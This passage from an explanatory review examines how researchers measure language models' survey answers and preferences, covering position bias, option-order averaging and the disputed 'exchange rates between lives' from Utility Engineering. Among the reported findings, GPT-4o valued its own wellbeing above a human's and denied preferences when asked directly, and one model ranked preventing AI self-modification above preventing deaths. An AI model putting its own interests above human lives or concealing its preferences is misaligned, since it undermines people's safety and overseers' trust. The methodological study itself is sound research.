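Three more alterations served as controls, because earlier research had found that they don't change people's answers. One introduced typing errors, one swapped two neighbouring letters in a word, and one scrambled all of a word's letters except the first and last. Tjuatja and colleagues drew 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. For each alteration, they tested whether the average shift in the relevant answers differed from zero. A human-like model's answers would shift in the same direction as people's under the first five alterations and would not shift under the controls.

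No model showed human-like shifts for all five alterations. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest with four, but on the forbidding alteration its answers moved 42 points in the opposite direction from people's. The controls mattered most for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Leading phrases raised the share of the suggested answer by 5.5 points, which alone would look like a human tendency to agree, but scrambling letters in the same questions lowered that answer's share by 28.7 points. Chat training increased sensitivity to such harmless edits. When an edit significantly affected both a base Llama 2 model and its chat version, the effect on the chat version was 81% larger on average.

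Tjuatja and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to people, so the human results in the comparison come from earlier studies. Scrambling a word is also a bigger change for a model than for a human reader, because it breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

A follow-up by Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, covered 37,975 question variations. In English, the models leaned toward "no", the opposite of the human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

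### Newer models and other surveys

The census study and the test of wording effects used models that are now old, but later studies with other questionnaires show that the format still matters. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions with four-point scales to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the scale, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the options shifted answers by about 0.20 on a similar scale.

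Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Another country's real answers would therefore have been a better guide than the model's imitation.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models' portrayals of different countries all sat near the middle of almost every cultural scale. A model that scores near the middle will seem to fit countries that also score there, just as evenly spread answers seem to fit divided groups. The study therefore uses a measure of fit that accounts for this tendency.

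How human a model looks can also depend on how the tester draws its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small chat models 143 questions from the World Values Survey. When Mistral's model reasoned first and the tester drew random samples of its answers, their mean squared difference from Americans' answers was 0.022, about the same as between Western countries. When the software always took the most likely token, the difference was 0.188. The largest difference between any two countries in the comparison was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

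Other researchers have made the uniform distribution the zero point of their scale. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and scored models by

S = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from uniform to people)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the options' shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that gives every option an equal share scores 0. Of 45 models, the best scored 40.8, the best base model scored 15.9, and ten scored below 0. Chat training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered it where the normalised entropy of people's answers was above about 0.8. Part of this is again arithmetic, since a base model's spread-out answers are bound to be close to those of an evenly divided population.

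*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose average answers would be equally accurate. On 961 questions from established surveys, equal shares are worth 4 people and the 16 models are worth between 6 and 23, with Claude Fable 5.2 highest and GPT-6 Astra second at 21. By the paper's formula, equal shares are worth 24 people on a question that splits the population 60–40, but only about half a person on one that splits it 90–10.

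For a claim about a particular group, the whole population's answers are a more demanding baseline than equal shares for each answer. In weekly US polls, using the overall result to predict the answers of each of 20 groups was as accurate as polling 15 members of the group. Without that result in the prompt, the GPT and Claude models were as accurate as polling between 6 and 27 members, so some did worse than the overall result alone.

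These newer scores don't overturn the census result, because they come from a different task. Hu et al. and Bang et al. asked chat models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. That tests what a model knows about people, but it is weak evidence of which option the model itself would choose.

### No opinion, a mixture of people or no engagement

An even spread of answers could mean that the model has no preference, that it imitates a population whose members disagree, or that it isn't responding to the content.

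"No preference" is an awkward reading of the census results, because the questions ask for facts about a person and a base model's task is to predict the text that comes next. Most people didn't give birth in the past year, so an even split on that question is a bad prediction rather than a neutral position. Telling the open models to answer as if they lived in a US household made little difference. A model could in principle lack a preference on opinion questions, but an even spread of answers isn't good evidence that it does. People with weaker opinions are easier to sway with a change of wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues found no link in seven of the nine models between how spread out the answers were and how far they shifted when the wording changed.

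A model that imitated a mixture of Americans would reproduce the actual split on each question, and each imitated person's answers would fit together. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in whole questionnaires, with the earlier answers summarised in each new prompt. They generated 500 questionnaires with GPT-4 and 100,000 with each of the other models. A simple classifier could tell these from real census records with more than 90% accuracy. Libovický found a similar problem with Mistral's model. In the setting where it matched Americans best, the correlations between its answers to different questions differed more from the human pattern than any two countries' correlations differed from each other. The title of a 2026 study, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, states a related limitation of chat models.

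The small models' strong preference for one letter fits the explanation that they don't use the content of the questions. This explanation is less convincing for the large base models. Llama-30B did far better than chance on exam questions in much the same format, so a model of that size can connect letters with the content of the options. Letter probabilities may be a poor way to measure what it has learned about people. Hu and colleagues found that, for chat models at least, stated percentages matched human answers much better than letter probabilities did.

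A tester can make indifference easier to recognise by offering it as an answer. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose the midpoint in every comparison on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. Every country's average score was therefore 0.50. Random picking would also give that average in the long run, but the normalised entropy of the answers was 0, so they weren't random. This doesn't prove indifference, because training to give safe answers could produce the same result.

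## Exchange rates between lives: averaging over both option orders

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices and found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues tested this result by offering GPT-4o a "No preference" answer. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated the ratio, which GPT-4o never stated itself, from thousands of one-letter answers. The calculation depends on how they treated answers that changed when the options swapped places.

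### From one-letter answers to a ratio

In each prompt, the model must choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from a terminal illness in one country or some number in another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair ten times in each order and pooled the 20 replies. If the model chose one outcome in 14 of them, they recorded a 70% preference for that outcome.

A set of 500 outcomes forms 124,750 pairs. To limit the number of queries, the standard procedure asked about roughly 9,000 of them. After a random first batch, it concentrated on pairs whose outcomes looked close in value and had appeared in few comparisons. The order of the options is most likely to decide the answer when the outcomes are close in value.

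The next step was to fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value of an outcome x to the language model varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. The mean is the outcome's utility. The approach resembles Bradley–Terry, except that each outcome also has its own variance.

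An exchange rate needs utilities for several quantities of the same good, such as 1, 10 and 100 lives saved in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They excluded any good that the curve fitted poorly. The exchange rate is the number of American lives whose utility equals that of one Japanese life. If both curves have the same slope a, it is

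exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

An invented example shows how sensitive the exchange rate is. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the Japanese curve lies 1.15 above the American one. The exchange rate is then exp(2.3), or about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the same gap means that the model chooses to save one Japanese person over one American 87% of the time. A change of wording that lowered the 87% to 72% would halve the gap and reduce the rate to 3.2. If the slope halved instead, because the model responded less to the number of people saved, the rate would rise to about 100. The rate therefore depends on both how much the model favours one country and how little it responds to the number of people saved.

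Using the same method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They call such results deeply ingrained biases and note that the model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

### Always answering A as a sign of indifference

Order effects became rarer as models grew, but they didn't disappear. In five randomly chosen pairs on which the models had no confident preference, GPT-4o often leaned toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward B, whichever outcome the letter stood for. In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to pick a letter, much as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. If a model always answers A, averaging over both orders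 gives each outcome 50%, which is how the Thurstonian model represents indifference. On this view, the average correctly shows that the model has no preference.

One of their two pieces of evidence is that averaging improves the fit. They held back some pairs, fitted utilities to the rest, and counted how often the utilities predicted the model's choice on the held-back pairs. Across a wide range of models, the predictions were markedly more accurate when the data combined both orders.

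The other is a series of choices between a car and a sum of money. The table shows GPT-4o's answers.

| Sum of money | Money is A, car is B | Car is A, money is B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) |

GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car, regardless of the order of the options. Only at $3,000 was its answer A in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model's preferences are meaningful and that answering A in both orders indicates that it has no strong opinion.

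The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a baseline, a simulated model that picks A or B at random. Its fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of the held-back choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. Its average confidence, meaning the share of replies that went to the more popular option in each pair, was 58.7%, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4o. Random picks give an average confidence above 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. On average, about 58.8% of them fall on the majority side.

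This rules out random answers, but a model that always answers A is a more relevant comparison for order effects. After averaging, that model's confidence would be exactly 50% on every pair. GPT-4o's was 90.3%, so it can have given the same letter throughout both orders on at most about 19% of the pairs, even if all its other answers were unanimous. Most of its choices therefore depended on the content of the options. The disputed answers are a minority, but they lie near the point of equal value, which an exchange rate is meant to locate.

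### Would averaging help anyway?

The better fit is weak evidence for indifference, because averaging would improve the fit even if the order effect were only a nuisance. Suppose X is worth 2 to a model, Y is worth 1 and Z is worth 0, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 1.5. The model picks the option with the higher total, and it is never indifferent between any two options.

A tester who asks about each pair in only one order may list Y before X, Z before Y, and X before Z. The model then picks Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, and no set of utilities can reproduce this cycle. If the tester picks each order at random, a cycle appears one time in four, and half the time the answers form a consistent ranking with Y in the wrong place. Asking about each pair in both orders removes the problem. X and Y split 50–50, Y and Z split 50–50, and X beats Z every time. Utilities that rank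 X above Y above Z fit these shares well, although the model has a real preference in both tied pairs.

The car example has the same weakness. A fixed bonus for the first option decides the answer when the two options are close in value, but not when they are far apart. A model with such a bonus could also choose the car at $1,000, the first option at $3,000 and the money at $10,000. Testing only three amounts doesn't show how wide the range is in which the model picks the first option. If GPT-4o also answered A in both orders at $2,000 and at $5,000, it couldn't be strictly indifferent between the car and the money at both amounts, since it presumably prefers $5,000 to $2,000.

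An indifferent model should give the letter A the same probability in both orders, while a model with a hidden preference should give A a higher probability when A labels the option it prefers, even if it picks A both times. Counts of the model's choices pooled over both orders can't distinguish these two cases.

The ambiguity affects exchange rates less than claims about the strength of a preference. If the bonus is the same in both orders, the average still crosses 50% exactly where the two options are equal in value, so the rate doesn't change. But the rate is harder to estimate, because the averaged curve is flatter at the crossing. With a bonus of 1.5 on the Thurstonian scale and a combined variance of 1, the curve is only about a third as steep there as it would be without the bonus. A preference that would produce a 69% share without the bonus produces 57% with it, which is hard to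 distinguish from a tie in 20 replies.

### A rerun with reworded options

In an online discussion of the paper, the commenter nostalgebraist reported rerunning the released code with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In one early test, GPT-4o-mini chose between saving a Muslim from a terminal illness and receiving $30. It chose the money with a probability of 68% when the life was option A, but chose the life with a probability of 99.999% when the money was option A.

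GPT-4o-mini favoured option B in both orders, but more strongly in one, so choosing the same letter twice didn't indicate indifference here. Averaging the two shares gives the life 66%, a mild preference. Averaging on the scale of odds, as PriDe does, gives 99.5%. If the figures are right, the averaging in *Utility Engineering* would make an overwhelming preference look weak.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, couldn't reproduce the $30 answer. When he tried the prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95% of the time. He added that sums of money ranked near the bottom in this experiment, so they hardly affected the exchange rates. Nostalgebraist reran the prompt and got two different results, sometimes about 60–40 for the money and sometimes about 90–10 for the life. The $30 answer is weak evidence about GPT-4o-mini, though nostalgebraist used it only to introduce a broader point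 about how models read the question.

When GPT-4o-mini explained why it chose the money, it mentioned the tangible benefit to itself and gave no sign that it thought the sick person would die as a result. Nostalgebraist suggested that the model was comparing two pieces of good news rather than deciding which of two events would happen. To rule out that reading, nostalgebraist reworded each option to say that the other outcome would not happen. For example, "600 Christians are saved" became "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die", and the other option changed to match. The table shows GPT-4o's exchange rates with each wording.

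| Exchange rate | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the gaps between them shrank sharply. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave a ratio of about six to one, compared with the roughly ten to one reported in the paper. The rerun used letter probabilities instead of counting replies.

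Mazeika replied that he and his colleagues had meant the model to compare the states of the world implied by hearing the news. He didn't expect the same utilities when the options were made mutually exclusive, because that describes different states. Nostalgebraist answered that the paper's phrase "the value of Lives in the United States" then means something unusual. News that an American has recovered from malaria also implies that an American had malaria, which is surprising and bad, while the same news from Nigeria implies little beyond the recovery. A model could therefore value the two lives equally and still prefer the Nigerian news. Mazeika objected that the actual prompts were about terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so they had no such hidden implication. He also said that they specified people "who would otherwise die", which in his view already made the options exclusive.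 Nostalgebraist doubted that the prompts behind the published chart included that phrase, because the released code appeared to load results from a version without it.

Mazeika's two defences are hard to combine. If the original prompt already implied that the other group would die, spelling this out should have changed little. If the prompt didn't imply it, the exchange rates don't measure what readers would assume they do. But the rewording doesn't isolate the effect of stating exclusivity, because it also puts deaths into both options and names both groups in each, which might prompt a model to treat the groups more equally.

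Mazeika conceded that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people. This greatly qualifies the headline ratio, which describes GPT-4o's answers when it has to reply immediately. Reasoning can also stop a model from giving the same option letter every time.

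### A price for being in the favoured position

Nostalgebraist also asked what would happen if being in the favoured position had its own utility, and guessed that it would be worth a great deal of money or many lives. Because the favoured position can differ between questions, the fit would have to treat each outcome as two, one in the favoured position and one in the other. Mazeika pointed to the appendix on indifference and said he didn't understand the proposal. Nostalgebraist explained it, then doubted that it was a good idea and accepted that the argument about neutrality made sense.

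Wang and colleagues later built a position term like the proposed one into their Bradley–Terry fit. Even the car example can limit the size of the position effect, if we assume that the utility of money is logarithmic and that being listed first adds a fixed bonus. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car when the car came first, and chose the car over $1,000 when the money came first. Together, these choices imply that the bonus is worth less than multiplying the money by about 3.2, which is half of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale.

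Nostalgebraist also observed that the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, but that the models seemed to get such obvious pairs right when asked directly. If GPT-4o gets them right in both orders, being first is worth less than a one-third increase in money, which would tighten the limit. GPT-4o always answers A when the car is compared with $3,000, so the car's value would then lie between $2,250 and $4,000. That is close to a tie and supports the appendix. However, two sums are easier to compare than a sum and a car, and being first may matter more when the comparison is hard. Order effects that make a model choose a plainly worse option, as in some comparisons of résumés and colours, would count against the indifference account.

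### Changing one option step by step

A good fit to one set of choices doesn't show that a model would respond sensibly if the options changed a little. *Incoherent Values?* tests whether models do so, using 100 "ladders" based on outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder consists of an original outcome, three worse versions and three better ones. The researchers compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

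When two steps of the same ladder were compared directly, models picked the higher one in 90.8% to 99.4% of cases. But when the steps were compared with the other outcomes, the win rate never fell as the steps got higher in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences, averaged over 16 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, at 80.1%. Indifference doesn't seem to explain the failures, because most win rates were near 0% or 100% rather than 50%.

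The measure has its own baseline problem, because a sequence fails if it dips even slightly at any step but passes if it never moves. A model that always answers A would score 50% at every step and pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also unusually flat curves, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of its sequences showed a statistically significant trend. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from GLM-4.5, a base model measured by its letter probabilities. Probabilities are almost never exactly tied, so tiny dips that would not have shown up in replies count as failures. The model's score is still far above chance, since seven random numbers would be in the right order only once in 5,040 tries, and 87.4% of its sequences had a significant trend.

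The scores therefore don't rank models reliably by coherence, but the dips are a problem for exchange rates, because finding how many lives equal one other life requires choices that change in an orderly way as the number grows. Dips were relatively rare for lives. When models answered without reasoning, 68% of sequences in the category "life and species" never fell, compared with 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89% and 39%.

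*Utility Engineering* had found that coherence grows with a model's size, but *Incoherent Values?* found no clear sign of this. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5's chat version from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Equal answers, other contexts and newer models

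Khan and colleagues used the same 11 countries as the original exchange rates in the test where GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair. They averaged ratings instead of fitting logarithmic curves, so their four-point scale reproduces a hierarchy but not the ten-to-one ratio.

Their result is hard to reconcile with the indifference account. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the countries, as its midpoint answers suggest, and expresses indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders, its forced choices should have averaged 50–50 and the exchange rates should have been close to 1. Instead, they produced a hierarchy. Either GPT-4o has a preference that its midpoint answers don't show, or forcing a choice makes something weaker than a preference look like one. Averaging over both orders can't settle which is true, because it removes only the effects of order.

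Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes and found that the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated programming text. But utilities can correlate strongly and still give very different exchange rates. In the invented example, a shift of less than 0.6 in the utility gap between two countries cut the rate from ten to about three, on a scale where the real utilities ran from roughly −3 to 3.

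In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and each pair appeared ten times in each order in every context. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

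These rates are not directly comparable with ten to one, because Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. A rate can therefore become very large when the second utility is near zero. The baseline for the 2.47 should also be above 1, since the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect. Their other experiment, which ranked countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, included a better comparison. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in the randomness of the replies.

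The bare question, which earlier work had treated as neutral, gave the second most unusual rankings, after the Reddit post. Some comparisons between lives and the AI's own interests also depended on the context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them when it was asked the bare question.

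Later users of the method still present the options in both orders, but they differ in how they treat unusable replies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each one as half a vote for each option, as if the model were indifferent. It also checks that saving more people of the same country or religion gets a higher utility. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and it drops unusable replies. If 12 of 20 replies favour X, 2 favour Y and 6 are unusable, X gets 75% when the unusable replies are split and 85.7% when they are dropped.

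The dashboard asks each question only once in each order and records a tie if the model's choice changes with the order. A tie could reflect indifference, a position bias that hides a preference, or chance, and a single pair of replies isn't enough to tell which. The dashboard's description of its method gives the purpose of the two orders as "to cancel position bias" and doesn't mention indifference.

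A blogger reran the lives experiment on models from 2025 and still found large gaps for some groups, although Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. Among the immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least, though the two terms refer to largely the same people. Averaging over both option orders does not remove this effect of wording, because both orders contain the same words.

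## Résumé and colour comparisons: telling ties from distorted choices

When swapping the order of two options changes a model's answer, the model may have no preference between them, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, or it may have a preference that the order overrode. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary propose a way to tell these cases apart in *Fragile Preferences* (2025). They had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, choose between job candidates and between colours.

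### Two tasks at four levels of quality

In the résumé task, the model plays a hiring manager and names the stronger of two candidates. GPT-4o-mini wrote résumés for four professions at four quality levels: Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. Yin and colleagues added invented names and addresses, and ran each pair of résumés with the names exchanged and with the order reversed. The colour task asks which of two colours is best for a child's room. Each option is only a word or two long, so little besides the colour could influence the choice. The colours also had four levels, from Ideal to Harsh, and each pair appeared 50 times in each order.

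Both options in a pair came from the same level, and the researchers picked pairs in which neither option won consistently. Their results therefore apply to close choices and can't show how often order decides an ordinary one.

The table gives the percentage of answers that went to the first option. The levels of the two tasks share a column only for convenience.

| | Best / Ideal | Good / Fair | Mediocre / Plain | Weak / Harsh |
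|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés: Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés: Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Colours: GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colours: Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours: Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colours: Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Every model favoured the first option at the top level and the second at the bottom, though they switched at different points. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare options with a reference point learned in training, overrating the first of two good options and underrating the first of two poor ones. They concede that this doesn't explain the three-option results. At the three lower levels, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle of three résumés 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Claude 3 Haiku picked the middle of three Harsh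 colours 69% of the time, but the middle option was never Llama 3 8B's most frequent choice.

### Names and gender

The names also affected the choices, although all of them were common among white Americans. In the three-way résumé comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times; an even split would have been 32 each. GPT-4o-mini chose each name between 26 and 38 times, which Yin and colleagues interpreted as minimal name bias.

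Those counts are too even for that reading, because by the paper's test, random picking would produce such an even spread only about three times in 10,000. Position bias would produce it easily. Each trio of candidates appeared in all six orders, so a model that always picks the middle one gives every name two wins out of six, even if it would otherwise favour some names. In the two-way comparisons, GPT-4o-mini did show a slight preference among the male names.

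The same problem affects the finding that position bias is stronger than gender bias. In 1,024 further comparisons per model, each between a man and a woman, the models leaned toward women. Yin and colleagues measured both biases with Cohen's h, which is 0 for a 50–50 split and 1.57 for 100–0.

| Model | Position | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.76 | 0.18 |
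| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.22 |

(Llama's 0.46 corresponds to picking the favoured position 72.3% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives 86.5%, which would make it about 0.82.)

The measured gender bias is small partly because of position bias. Each gender came first equally often, so if position decides nearly every answer, the women's share must stay near 50%. In the only case with no clear position bias, Claude 3 Haiku's choices between Best candidates, women won 71% of the time.

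### Robust, fragile and indifferent

The test for a hidden preference varies the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. The software divides each option's score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. At T = 1, the model's own probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches 0, the model picks the higher-scoring option every time, so a 60–40 lean becomes 100–0. Yin and colleagues ask about a pair equally often in both orders and compare the overall share of X at different temperatures.

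- A preference for X is robust if X wins in both orders at temperature 0.
- It is fragile if the order decides at temperature 0, so that each option gets 50%, but X gets more than 50% at a higher temperature.
- The model is indifferent if each option gets 50% at every temperature.

The fixed position bonus from the previous section shows why this works. Suppose the bonus is worth m points of score and the preference for X is worth d. X then leads by d + m in the favoured position and by d − m in the other. If d is above zero but smaller than m, the model at temperature 0 always picks the option in the favoured position, just as it would if it were indifferent. But at T = 1, X's shares in the two orders average to exactly 50% only if d is zero.

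When Claude 3 Haiku chose between black and hot pink for a child's room at temperature 0, it nearly always named whichever colour came second. At temperature 1, it still chose the second colour in 85 of 100 comparisons, but in a larger run of 600, it chose black 61% of the time. An indifferent model would choose each colour equally often when it came second, but together these figures imply that Haiku chose black about 96% of the time in that position and hot pink only about 74%.

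The preference for black is therefore fragile. When black comes first at temperature 0, the model picks hot pink, which is the worse option judged by its own choices at temperature 1. Because those choices favour black, the model can't be breaking a tie here.

The lean was statistically significant in 8 of 12 colour pairs and 5 of 12 résumé pairs. Seven of the 24 pairs remain significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. The colour leans may not reflect preferences, because the model answers with the colour's name and "black" may be a more probable word than "hot pink". The résumé results are less open to this explanation, because each résumé appeared equally often under both names. Llama 3 8B had the largest résumé lean, choosing one of two Mediocre résumés 66% of the time. So some order effects override a preference, though the 11 pairs without a significant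 lean are compatible with indifference.

### When raising the temperature doesn't help

These results are also compatible with a position bias so strong that the method can't detect a preference. GPT-4o-mini picked the first of two Best résumés every time, even at temperature 1, and the two résumés each got 50% in the larger run. Suppose a preference for résumé X adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, while the favoured position adds 6 and the other position subtracts 6. X then wins 99.9% of the time in the favoured position and 0.7% in the other, or 50.3% overall. With 300 replies per order, X would win only about two in the unfavoured position. Without the position effect, it would win 73% of the time.

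Yin and colleagues stopped at temperature 1. A temperature of 3 would raise the 50.3% to 53.5%, but Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that higher temperatures spread probability over the model's whole vocabulary, so more replies will name neither option. Where a developer reveals the probabilities, a tester can compare them across the two orders instead.

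The method is also less reliable for measuring how strong a preference is. Yin and colleagues say that if a model at temperature 1 picks one option 60% of the time in one pair and 80% of the time in another, its preference is stronger in the second pair. That holds only if position bias is about equal in both pairs. A preference worth 1 point with no position bias gives 73%, while a preference worth 2 points with a position bias of 4 gives only 56%. The table of first-option shares suggests that such differences in position bias are common.

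### Position bias grows with uncertainty

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) varied how clear the right answer was. It gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage that contained the right answer. The next version left out the passage. The last replaced both answers with absurd ones and told the model to pick the more plausible one.

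With the passage, moving the right answer from first to second place changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points in four of the models, and by 9.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the passage, the change ranged from 3 to 37 points. With two absurd answers, moving one of them changed its share of the choices by 18 to 54 points. Labruna and colleagues say the effect of position grows exponentially with uncertainty, but three levels of uncertainty are too few to establish that, and the effect in Gemma-3-12B was almost the same with and without the passage. Still, in all five models, position mattered far more with two absurd answers than with the passage.

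Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern in choices with no correct answer. They had models choose between two investments described by expected return and risk, showed each pair in both orders, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. Across seven open models, this never happened in 1,260 pairs where one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs that the model should have valued about equally. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) also reports the largest order effect between options that models otherwise preferred about equally.

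Close contests are common. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. The share of pairs in which a model picked the same position both times ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

This pattern doesn't show whether order effects reflect indifference, because a fixed position bonus would also produce it. Where the pattern holds, though, a fragile preference can do only limited harm. In the investment test, order never made a model choose the clearly worse option.

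### A meaningless pair as the neutral reference

Position bias tends to be largest when two options give a model nothing to prefer, such as when they are identical or absurd. Using the split on these pairs as a baseline can therefore overstate the bias in real choices. When Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models two identical investments, nine put an average of at least 95% of their probability on one of the two letters.

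In the invented example from the first section, the model picked X in 94.7% of its usable answers when X came first. Suppose it also picked the first of two identical options 95% of the time. A tester who used that 95% as the neutral point and asked only with X first would conclude that the model had no preference, or even leaned slightly toward Y. But the answers from both orders together show a clear preference for X. In actual tests, Gemma 4 put nearly all its probability on B when the investments were identical, but its average position bias on real trade-offs was equivalent to a split of only 64–36.

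A model's position bias on a meaningless pair can even run in the opposite direction from its bias on a real pair. Labruna and colleagues also showed the models pairs of Reddit comments and asked which was more persuasive. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 1.5 and Phi-4 favoured the second comment, although they had favoured the first of two absurd answers. A real pair from the same test may not be a better reference. GPT-4o-mini chose the first option 100% of the time for the Best résumés and 0% of the time for the Weak ones. In the investment test, Qwen 3 8B's estimated bias favoured the first option in one set of pairs and the second option in another.

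A model may have preferences even among options that look meaningless to a tester. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two random numbers, two common first names or two invented cities, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, and the name more popular for babies born in 2020 65% to 75% of the time. Blumer and colleagues compared these patterns with 25,000 random rankings of the same items, because even an arbitrary ranking will favour some features by chance. The bias towards the first option also depended on the content. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, but the first of two numbers only 63%.

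Some models sometimes refuse to choose. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a test with two job candidates who had the same traits, listed in a different order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, and ChatGPT refused in some cases. About a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the absurd answers were unusable, compared with fewer than 1% when it had the passage. A baseline built on the remaining replies leaves out the cases that came closest to showing no preference between the options.

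A model that splits almost evenly on a meaningless pair can still be swayed by position on other pairs. Llama 3.1 8B divided its probability about 58–42 between identical investments, but it picked the same position in both orders for 38% of the pairs that it should have valued about equally. Its preferences on those pairs were so weak that a small position bias outweighed them. Swapping the options in the pair under test takes one more question and measures the bias on that pair.

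## Value dilemmas: when always giving the same letter looks like neutrality

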